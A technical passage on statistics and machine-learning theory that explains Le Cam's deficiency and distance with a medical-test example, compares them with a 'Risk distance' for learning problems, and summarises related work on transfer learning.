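Suppose θ is 0 or 1, and a medical test reports it wrongly with probability 0.1 in E and 0.2 in F. Reversing the report from E with probability 0.125 raises its error rate to 0.2, so δ(E, F) = 0. In the other direction, no transformation can bring the error rate of F below 0.2 for both values of θ, so δ(F, E) = 0.1. Le Cam's distance is the larger of the two deficiencies, which is 0.1 here.

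Mariucci (2016) explains in *Le Cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* that, for any loss between 0 and 1 and any procedure based on F, some procedure based on E has a risk that is higher by at most the deficiency δ(E, F) for every θ. *On statistical Calderón problems* (2019) notes that deficiencies satisfy the triangle inequality, so here too one can bound the effect of successive changes by adding their deficiencies. When both experiments produce the same kind of data, Le Cam's distance is at most the largest total variation distance between P_θ and Q_θ over all θ, according to *Asymptotic equivalence for density estimation and gaussian white noise* (2015).

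A supervised learning problem becomes an experiment if the response takes the place of θ and the input that of the data. But an experiment does not specify how often each response occurs, which loss applies or which predictors are allowed, so Le Cam's distance has to cover every bounded loss and every decision rule. The Risk distance covers only the loss and predictors that each problem specifies.

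Suppose θ in the medical example is a fair coin flip and the loss is 1 for an error. If H contains every function of the test report, the Risk distance is 0.1, the same as Le Cam's distance. If H contains only constant predictions, the Risk distance is 0, because none of them uses the report. The Risk distance is symmetric, so unlike the two deficiencies, it does not show which test is more informative.

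*Le Cam meets LeCun* (2014) brought deficiency into machine learning and made the loss part of a learning problem. It also defines a problem by five components, but one of them is a set of possible actions instead of a set of candidate predictors.

Akdemir (2025), in *Le Cam Distortion*, applied deficiency to transfer learning, where the training data may be sharp images and the later data blurred ones. Many methods give both kinds of image similar internal representations, which can destroy detail in the sharp ones. Akdemir instead learns to simulate the blurred data from the sharp data. In an image classification experiment, this preserved 81.2% accuracy on the original images, while alignment with CycleGAN caused a 34.7% drop. The guarantee for the transferred risk depends on the quality of the simulation, which the practical method measures with a substitute for the total variation distance.
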